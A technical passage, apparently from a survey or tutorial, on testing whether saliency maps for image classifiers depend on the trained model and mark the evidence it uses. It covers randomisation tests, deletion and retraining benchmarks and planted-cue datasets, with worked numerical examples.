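| Occlusion | Size and step of the square | Signed | Scores only | Hundreds forward |
| SEAMS | Pixel | Between 0 and 1 | Gradients | 2,000 rounds of both |
| Attention rollout | Patch | Positive only, same for every class | Attention weights | 1 forward |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | Patch | Positive only | All layers, attention weights and their gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward for slopes and 1 for relevance |

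## Checking that the map depends on the trained model

A saliency map can look convincing and still contain no information about the classifier. An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, would outline the hull and rigging of a boat on a calm sea. The outline would have strong object focus, but it would be the same for every model because the filter uses only the photograph. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives edge detectors as the classic example of attractive maps that are useless for finding faults in a model. Before comparing models by their maps, it is therefore worth checking that the maps change when the model does.

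### Random weights and shuffled labels

The standard check consists of two tests that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) describes the first as a cascade. The tester makes a map from the trained network, replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers, and makes a new map. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well, and so on to the layer nearest the image, making a new map each time. By the end, the weights learned in training are gone, so a map that still looks the same cannot have been showing what the network had learned.

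The second test uses another network of the same design, trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. This network can only memorise, and in the 2018 experiments it passed 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should at least differ from those of the properly trained network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* goes further and says they should not highlight the parts of an image that identify the true class. That is a little strong, since a network that has memorised a picture of a digit may well be using the digit's pixels.

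The 2018 experiments randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also covered two smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), which served for the shuffled labels too. Four numbers measured the similarity of two maps:

- the rank correlation of the pixel values with their signs
- the same correlation without the signs
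- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the maps patch by patch
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map

When the experimenters compared real maps with random noise, all four came within 0.005 of zero.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a great deal as the weights became random, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the SmoothGrad map turned into a noisy edge picture instead of pure noise. The gradient times input map kept the outline of a bird throughout. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that both tests were failed by guided backpropagation and by Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps with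 trained and random weights.

### Why edges survive

Part of the reason is how convolutional networks work. For example, a network with a single filter that covers two neighbouring pixels might receive a row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4. The filter's weights are 0.5 for the left pixel and −0.3 for the right one, as if drawn at random. The network applies a ReLU to each response and adds up the results.

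| Pair of pixels | Response | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A pixel inside a flat stretch belongs to two active pairs, so its slope is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. At the edge, the ReLU blocks one pair, so the slope is −0.3 for the last dark pixel and 0.5 for the first bright pixel. Without the two end pixels, the gradient map is 0.2, −0.3, 0.5, 0.2, so the edge stands out even though the network is untrained.

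Guided backpropagation goes further and nearly reconstructs the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. An invented patch of two pixels, with the values 3 and 1, shows the mechanism. Eight filters point in eight directions, and four of them respond positively to the patch:

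- (1, 0), with a response of 3
- (1, 1), with a response of 4
- (0, 1), with a response of 1
- (1, −1), with a response of 2

The ReLU outputs zero for the other four filters. Suppose the network has two copies of every filter, one that raises the "boat" score and one that lowers it by the same amount. The plain gradient adds each of the four active filters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which gives (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals and keeps only the copies that raise the score, which sum to (3, 1), the patch itself. If the "car" score has the opposite weights, guided backpropagation keeps the other copies and produces (3, 1) again.

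The sum is exact here because of the choice of filters. With many random filters, the average of those that respond to a patch has the same direction as the patch, and the overlapping patches add up to an approximate copy of the image. The plain gradient keeps its random plus and minus signs, so it yields noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Extra layers barely change the result. The deconvolutional method of Zeiler and Fergus behaves similarly if the network uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring responses.

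The proof does not carry over directly to trained weights. Trained filters point in fewer directions, so patches that none of them respond to can drop out of the map. In a trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, the guided backpropagation map of a tabby cat lost some of the background, but the map stayed almost the same whichever class Nie and colleagues chose. So a map can have object focus that is unrelated to the chosen class. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also point to Sixt and colleagues (2020), who examined why methods that alter the backward pass fail.

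### Signs, noise and the similarity measure

Integrated Gradients multiplies an average slope by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Kokhlikyan and colleagues made maps from an Inception network with and without this multiplication. Once they had randomised three layers, the maps without it looked random, while the others still showed the image and had about twice the SSIM. Four invented pixels and a black baseline show why:

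| | Dark pixel | Dark pixel | Bright pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value × trained slope | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Value × random slope | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

In absolute values, both maps resemble the photograph, with small numbers on the dark pixels and large ones on the bright pixels. When the signs are kept, every pixel changes sign between the two maps. An absolute-value map of this kind would therefore highlight a white boat on a dark sea in any model, trained or not.

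Whether Integrated Gradients passes the weight test depends on how the maps are compared. It fails with absolute values and passes with signed ones, according to earlier work described in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023). In the experiments of Kokhlikyan and colleagues, rank correlation fell to about zero once the last layer was randomized, with or without multiplication by the input, while SSIM scores still differed between the two versions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports higher similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation for a transformer-type classifier.

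Noise can make a method look better than it is. Binder and colleagues start from the formula for SSIM, in which one factor is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

The covariance measures how much the two maps rise and fall together within a patch, and C is a small constant. With variances of 0.02 and C = 0.0009, a covariance of 0.01 gives a score of about 0.51, and a covariance of zero gives about 0.02. A program that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would produce maps with a covariance near zero, so it would get a nearly perfect result in the weight test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks somewhat resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its noisiness.

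Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by covering image regions in the order given by each map and recording how fast the class score fell. The ranking reversed in this test, with guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP doing clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

### The order of randomisation

Randomising the weights from the last layer backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If the early layers do not respond to flat water, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should give the water a value near zero in both cases, so the two maps will be similar even though the method is faithful. Binder and colleagues kept the first part of a trained VGG-16 and randomised everything after layer 12. Their LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left out the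 surface of a lake.

Strong responses also tend to survive randomization. Suppose a boat and the water activate equally many units, but the boat's responses are ten times as strong, and a unit in the next layer combines them all with random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula that puts the chance of the water contributing more than the boat at no more than about 3%. So the boat would probably dominate a faithful map even if the later layers were random.

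Skip connections add to the effect, because they carry information past a randomised layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated, and the maps hardly changed. The network had hardly changed, so a completely different map would have been wrong.

This objection applies to partial randomisation and to rankings based on it, but not to a map that stays the same when every weight is random. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, and recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check.

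### The task and the position of the object

Yona and Greenfeld also object that the maps from a trained network and a random network can agree even if the method is sound. On MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A trained network's map should fall on the digit, but a random network may respond to it too because nothing else is there. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object, which could have the same effect.

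Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would give. In one task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones. In another, some digits had an added rectangle or circle, and one network identified the added shape while another identified the digit. For a third task, they joined small ImageNet images in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to classify whichever image belonged to a fixed group of five classes, which it did with an accuracy of about 0.77. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas maps from a random network covered both images.

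Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed in all three tasks. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It is less reassuring for an object-focus comparison, which normally uses photographs with one main object. On such photographs, guided backpropagation's maps looked the same for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully designed test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

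A user can check whether object focus depends on training by using the same method and photographs to make maps from a randomly initialised copy of each model, then computing their object focus. If the random copy scores as high as the trained model, the score does not reflect training.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). The first, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing networks. It also randomises from the first layer upwards. Averaging made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

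The second repair, Efficient MPRT, needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one from a fully random copy. It does not compare them pixel by pixel. Instead it sorts the values of each map into bins and computes the entropy, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The score is

(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

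If entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Pure noise has about the same entropy for the trained and random networks, so it scores near zero and no longer automatically ranks highest. The score depends on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disorderly map, and Hedström and colleagues warn that the score may vary with object size.

Efficient MPRT ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every network and dataset, and in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below random noise, by small margins. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if any change counts. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests from 0 to 1 on how consistently they behaved under small and large disturbances. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and Efficient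 MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. This improvement is not enough to justify ranking saliency methods by their test scores.

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) adapts both 2018 tests to methods that attach an uncertainty to each map. The uncertainty should rise as the weights become random, and should be higher for a network trained on shuffled labels.

More recent papers mostly use the weight test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three fully connected layers of a VGG16 and, citing the test's known shortcomings, calls it a complementary diagnostic. Trędowicz and colleagues randomised all the weights at once and repeated their search for sufficient pixels on 100 ImageNet images. The correlation between the old and new masks was 0.28, and the area shared by the selected regions was only 4% of their combined area. This rules out the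 possibility that the method merely detects edges. But the overlap could also be low because the random network's output hardly depends on the image. Almost no pixels would then be needed to preserve that output, and a nearly empty mask would overlap little with the original.

Even a map that changes completely when the model's weights are randomized may partly depend on the architecture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports that maps from a ResNet34 with fully random weights were still slightly better than random noise at picking out pixels whose deletion lowers a classifier's score.

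Passing this test shows that the map depends on the weights, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats as a necessary condition, but not that the map marks the evidence the model used. A gradient map of the "car" logit would pass as easily as one of the "boat" logit, because it depends on the weights just as much, but it is the wrong map for explaining why the network answered "boat". Testing whether a map marks what the model uses requires removing pixels or planting a cue whose role is known.

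### Changes that should not move the map

The opposite kind of check changes something that doesn't affect the prediction. Kindermans and colleagues proposed one called input invariance in 2017. They add a constant to every input and adjust the bias in the network's first layer to cancel it, so the output for each photograph stays the same. Developers do something similar when they subtract the average colour from their images.

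In the three-pixel boat classifier, subtracting 0.5 from every pixel and adding 0.5 to the score leaves the output and the gradient map unchanged. But the mid-grey water now has a pixel value of 0, so it disappears from a map of gradient times input, as it did from the Integrated Gradients map with a mid-grey baseline. The Integrated Gradients map changes in the same way if the baseline stays at zero, but is unchanged if the baseline shifts with the input. Two models with different preprocessing therefore need baselines that represent the same colour. Otherwise their maps can differ in background focus even if the models give the same output for every photograph.

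Small changes to the photograph can also change a map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who manipulated maps with almost invisible changes to the image. In their own test, Kokhlikyan and colleagues changed pixel values by at most 0.02 and recorded the largest resulting change in the map, averaged over ten images. For Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication, this was 0.26 with the trained Inception network and 0.30 with random weights throughout. A stable map is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything. Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function made the maps more robust, but the maps then describe the modified network.

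Retraining is a bigger change than either of these. Training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, and a method that passes the weight test is sensitive to weights. Even equally accurate runs may therefore give different maps for the same photograph. With only one trained copy of each architecture, nobody can tell whether a difference in object focus comes from the architecture or the training run.

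## Checking that the map marks what the model uses

Faithfulness is how well a map marks the pixels that the model's output depends on. Researchers test it by removing the marked pixels and measuring how much worse the output gets, or by planting a cue that the model has to use and checking whether the map marks it.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the tester removes pixels or patches from a photograph in order of saliency, highest first, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. With a faithful map, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most salient patches first, so confidence should rise quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both tests in 2018. The score is the area under the confidence curve, as in this invented example of a boat:

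| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion in the map's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Deletion in random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Insertion in the map's order | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Insertion in random order | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

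The first step of the first row adds (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 × 0.25, or about 0.16, to the area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.38 for the map and −0.10 for the random order. It also presents a method that optimises these areas directly. A good score for a map made this way is weak evidence, because the method fits the map to the test.

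Saturation is a problem for deletion too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when either of two inputs is enough for the answer, the one deleted first appears useless.

A bigger problem is that a photograph with most of its pixels replaced is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained much of the information needed for the task. A steep deletion curve may therefore mean only that the classifier performs badly on altered photographs.

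The effect of removing pixels depends on what replaces them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of saliency methods is highly sensitive to this choice. However, Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods on four architectures and saw the same trends with black pixels, blur and noise.

A study of breast scans offers a way to reconcile the two. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps for a vision transformer that sorts MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They removed patches from 116 test scans in four ways. Three of them replaced the patch with a very dark value, a very bright value or the scan's own lowest value. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch's token from the attention computation, so it needs no replacement value. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

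| Order of removal | Very dark | Lowest value | Very bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that includes the gradients of one class. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average gradient.

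Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the maps depends strongly on how the patches are removed. Their deletion scores support a narrower conclusion, because the kind of removal changed the maps' distance from random order much more than their ranking. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had the two best scores with all four kinds of removal, and HiResCAM came last among the class-specific maps with all three replacement values. The top two swapped places, but their confidence intervals overlap widely. With very dark patches, every map scored about the same as random removal, while with attention masking the best maps scored 0.18 better than random.

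The class being explained also mattered. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for a plain attention map from the last layer. Some of the advantage of gradient methods over attention maps therefore comes from computing the map for a specific class. These results come from a single task, on which the classifier was right only 57% of the time. Attention masking also works only in transformers, so it can't provide a common test for a transformer and a convolutional network.

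Ordinary deletion tracks the score of one class, but Elisha and colleagues propose tracking the difference between the scores of two. For example, they remove the pixels that a map marks as favouring "convertible" over "sports car", and expect the probability of "sports car" to rise relative to that of "convertible".

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, to deal with the unfamiliar images. It has four steps:

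1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most salient pixels, say 30% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for other percentages, with several training runs for each.

Suppose accuracy on the intact images is 77%. Removing the 10%, 50% and 90% of pixels that the map ranks highest lowers it to 70%, 60% and 45%, while removing the same shares at random lowers it to 75%, 71% and 64%. The map passes this test because the pixels it marks hold more information about the label than randomly chosen ones.

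Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on a small artificial dataset, using a linear model with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They removed the useless inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made this order look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

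They then ran the test with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, food photographs and bird photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal at every percentage, and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, but two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

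Squaring without averaging made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random. Squaring cannot change the order of positive numbers, so this gain must come from how negative values or the three colours were handled. Part of the bad result may therefore come from how the experimenters turned each map into a ranking.

ROAR also favours smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurriness, probably because a network can often guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) demonstrates the bias directly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better,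 and slightly better than InputIBA, which makes finer maps. When the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the improvement can't be due to greater faithfulness.

Another drawback is that retraining produces a different model. If a boat classifier uses only the water, a faithful map marks the water and ROAR removes it, but the new network can learn to recognise hulls instead. If its accuracy stays the same, the test rejects a correct map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant cue is gone, which is why they test removing several percentages of pixels. Still, object and background often predict the same label, so ROAR is poorly suited to finding out which of the two a particular network uses.

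Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the comparison stricter. Their measure, DiffROAR, trains one network on only the most salient pixels and another on only the least salient:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the accuracies are 60% and 70%, the result is −10 points, and the map has ranked the pixels the wrong way round. The plain gradients of ordinary ResNets gave negative results on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, for every k below 40%. Networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead them, gave positive results.

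### Filling in from neighbouring pixels

ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the original network and makes the removed pixels less conspicuous. It fills each one with a weighted average of its neighbours. If some of those neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. In a row of four pixels with the values 0.3, missing, missing and 0.6, the missing values become 0.4 and 0.5, because each is the average of the pixels beside it.

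In the first table, the classifier's confidence for the boat fell from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 as black patches covered 25%, 50% and 75% of the image. If values from neighbouring pixels filled those areas instead, confidence might fall to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20. These smaller drops exclude some of the damage caused by the black patches themselves.

Like a blurred baseline, filling in fails to reveal when the model uses calm water, because it replaces the water with more calm water of almost the same colour. In textured areas, the filler is a smooth patch that may still be unlike the network's training images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports the bias towards blurriness for ROAD as well.

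Methods that search for a mask can exploit how a classifier responds to unfamiliar images. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that training against one fixed classifier may produce masks that fool it. Training against a changing pool of classifiers lowered the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.4%. But they concede that the resulting masks, despite their better object focus, may be unsuitable for explaining any particular classifier.

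### Objects pasted into scenes

Removal tests don't establish what the network used. Planting a cue can show this, but only if the network has to rely on the cue. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background predicted the animal perfectly, and said that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on those pictures and found that it was highly accurate with either the background alone or the animal alone, so a map that marked the animal would not have been wrong.

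Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, dealt with this by measuring what their networks used. For their dataset, BAM, they pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every combination appears in 1,000 images. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, and tested both with parts of the image missing:

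| Network | Whole image | Object on grey | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene labels | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. A faithful method should mark the dog much more strongly for the network with object labels. Yang and Kim's contrast score is the average map value on the object for that network minus the same average for the other network. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency maps, followed by SmoothGrad. The plain gradient had low contrast.

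Another experiment varied how useful the dog was as a cue. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered a scene network's accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, the drop was only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's maps closely tracked how useful the dog was, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline every time.

Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a dog until pasting it into a scene barely changed the network's output. Most methods still marked the area where the dog was pasted much more strongly with the dog than without it in over 80% of the images. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient.

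Zhou, Booth and colleagues object that a scene network could ignore a pasted object even if the object predicts the label. The 19-point fall in accuracy shows that the network did not ignore the dogs in bamboo forests. BAM's scores measure only whether maps mark too much, not whether they miss cues. Its objects are also large, a third to a half of the scene image, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid does little harm.

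### A block without information

Shah and colleagues built a simpler test, BlockMNIST, in which each image is a stack of two blocks. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square with diagonal lines, which carries no information about the class. Either block may be on top. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square almost never changed the networks' predictions, but the plain gradients of ordinary networks marked both blocks.

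The fault disappeared when the digit was always on top. Shah and colleagues call this fault feature leakage, because the gradient also marks the places where the evidence lies in other images. They proved that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. If there are ten positions and the signal appears in one of the first five, the gradient has the same size at all five and is zero at the rest.

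Such a map may correctly measure sensitivity, since a digit-like stroke drawn over the square could well change the score. But it is wrong to read it as a map of the evidence in this image. Boats also appear in different places across photographs, so a gradient on the water may mark a spot where other photographs have a boat.

The gradients of networks with adversarial training marked only the digit. Someone who compared the two kinds of network by their gradients would report better object focus for the adversarially trained ones, although both kinds used the digit and ignored the square.

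### Labels that only the cue predicts

Zhou, Booth and colleagues built a dataset that a network could classify accurately only by using a known cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of every image that had one of the labels, by adding a watermark, blur or noise or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy and must have relied almost entirely on the altered region.

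The score is the share of the map's total absolute value that falls on this region. It should be close to 100% whatever the region's size. None of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently scored that high. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the map on regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would put 40%.

The result also depended on the cue. Maps often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although a network can use a missing watermark as evidence for the other label. As accuracy rose during training, the cue's share rose consistently only for SHAP with a watermark. More visible cues did not reliably get a larger share either.

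A map can also mark a planted object that carries no information about the label. *Feature salience* (2026) compares networks trained on images with a watermark that predicts the label, a watermark that doesn't, or no watermark. Five methods, including Integrated Gradients, a gradient version of SHAP and two forms of LRP, all marked the watermark clearly in all three cases, much as an edge filter did. A watermark that stands out in such a map therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

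Changing the background gives a looser test of the same kind. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) replaced the backgrounds of photographs and applied five saliency methods to five classifiers. A ResNet-50 classified 95.9% of the original images correctly, but only 82.1% of those with backgrounds from another class. The share of saliency on the background stayed fairly stable regardless of changes in accuracy, and even plain black backgrounds received more saliency than the researchers expected.

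This result makes it risky to treat the background's share of a map as a measure of how much the network relies on the background. It doesn't clearly show that the maps failed, because nobody knows what share would be right. The maps also explained whichever class the network ranked first, so after a mistake they explained a different class from before.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Some results hold across datasets, but a method's record on one model is not enough to trust it on another. Hooker and colleagues found that the basic methods did worse than random on all three datasets, and the squared versions did better. However, the best method to build on was the plain gradient for ImageNet and food, and guided backpropagation for birds. Shah and colleagues found that the plain gradient ranked pixels the right way round in a small fully connected network for house numbers, no better than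 random in a similar network for clothes, and the wrong way round in ResNets on CIFAR-10.

Grad-CAM's results are more consistent. It was among the best methods with retraining on CIFAR-10, both in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* and in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). It also did well in BAM and on the breast scans. The table collects the main results, with a dash where none of these experiments covered the method:

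| Method | Retraining | BAM | Other planted cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Worse than random | Few false positives, low contrast | Marks the useless block; incomplete on the bird images |
| SmoothGrad | Worse than random; much better if squared | Second-best contrast | Incomplete on the bird images |
| Integrated Gradients | Worse than random | Marks a dog that has no effect | Marks a useless watermark |
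| Guided backpropagation | Worse than random | Hardly differs between networks | – |
| Grad-CAM | Among the best, on CIFAR-10 only | Best contrast, few false positives | Incomplete on the bird images |
| SHAP | Weak on CIFAR-10, in one version | – | Best on the bird images, but 69%; one version marks a useless watermark |
| LRP | – | – | Marks a useless watermark |

No method passes every test. Grad-CAM has the best overall record, though its smooth maps give it an advantage in tests that involve retraining. The tests with planted cues (BAM, BlockMNIST and the bird images) all used convolutional or fully connected networks, so they provide no direct evidence about maps for vision transformers.

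Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend testing the chosen saliency method before any real analysis by training models that have to use a known cue and checking whether the method marks it. Comparing two architectures requires running the same test on both, with random labels and a cue in the background. If both depend on the cue completely, but the method puts 70% of the map on it for one and 50% for the other, then a 20-point gap between their maps of real photographs could come from the method alone.

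## Why the marked pixels and the used evidence can differ

The quantity a saliency method computes differs from the evidence a classifier uses, so part of the gap seen in the failures on planted cues would remain even if every method were implemented perfectly. Toy classifiers with two inputs are enough to show this. In most of the examples below, o is the strength of the object's signal (a boat) and b is the strength of the background's (water).

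### A term that all the logits share

For example, a classifier with two classes, "boat" and "car", might have logits of 2o and −2o, where o is computed from the object. This classifier does not use the water. Adding 5b to both logits, where b is computed from the water, leaves the probabilities the same for every photograph, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With o = 1, the probability of "boat" is 0.98 in both versions.

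| Version | Boat logit | Gradient for (o, b) | Object's share of the gradient | Boat logit minus car logit | Gradient of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2o | (2, 0) | 100% | 4o | (4, 0) |
| With 5b added | 2o + 5b | (2, 5) | 29% | 4o | (4, 0) |

The two versions are in practice the same classifier, yet comparing their logit maps would show a large difference in object focus. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this point for any function added to all the logits and conclude that a single logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own.

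Other methods that explain the logit have the same problem. With o = b = 1 and a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 2 to the boat and 5 to the water. Hiding the water lowers the boat logit by 5, so a deletion test that tracks the logit would also rank the water as most important. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

Explaining the difference between two logits, or the log-probability, removes the problem because the shared term cancels. The correction by Shrikumar and colleagues also removes it, by subtracting the average over the two classes, 5b, which gives 2o and −2o again.

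The gradients of ordinary networks do show recognisable structure, and defenders of logit maps can point to this, adding that nobody includes such a term on purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation for the structure is that a logit can also serve as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, which makes the network a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. The gradient then points towards changes that would make the photograph more typical of "boat".

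To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra loss terms that moved the implicit density closer to the distribution of real images or further from it. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. Networks whose density was closer to the real images kept more of their accuracy. Their gradients also identified the pixels that mattered least to a network trained without the extra terms better than that network's own gradients did.

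That last result makes it harder to treat a gradient map as a record of the evidence one model uses. A network may have clearer maps because it has learned more about what photographs look like, even if it classifies no better. In this experiment, the network with clearer maps was less accurate than the ordinary network, at 72.20% against 78.01%.

Slopes of the log-probability can also mislead. At o = 1, the log-probability's slope for the boat is only about 0.07, because the classifier is nearly certain. Adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000b) changes the log-probability by at most 0.001, but it can change the slope for the water by as much as 1. Srinivas and Fleuret generalize this example to the training loss, and warn that noise from training can dominate the loss's slopes when a prediction is confident. SmoothGrad would average out such a fine ripple, and Integrated Gradients would attribute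 almost nothing to it.

People can also alter a model deliberately so that its maps change while its predictions hardly do.

### Background that corrects the reading of the object

A classifier may also need the background to interpret the object. Suppose that boats are paler than cars, but the light varies from day to day. The brightness of the object patch is s + d, where s is 1 for a boat and −1 for a car, and d is the light. The background patch shows only d. (Zero is an arbitrary brightness level here, so values can be negative.)

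| Photograph | Object patch, s + d | Background, d | Object patch minus background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a dull day | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat on a bright day | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Car on a dull day | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Car on a bright day | 2 | 3 | −1 |

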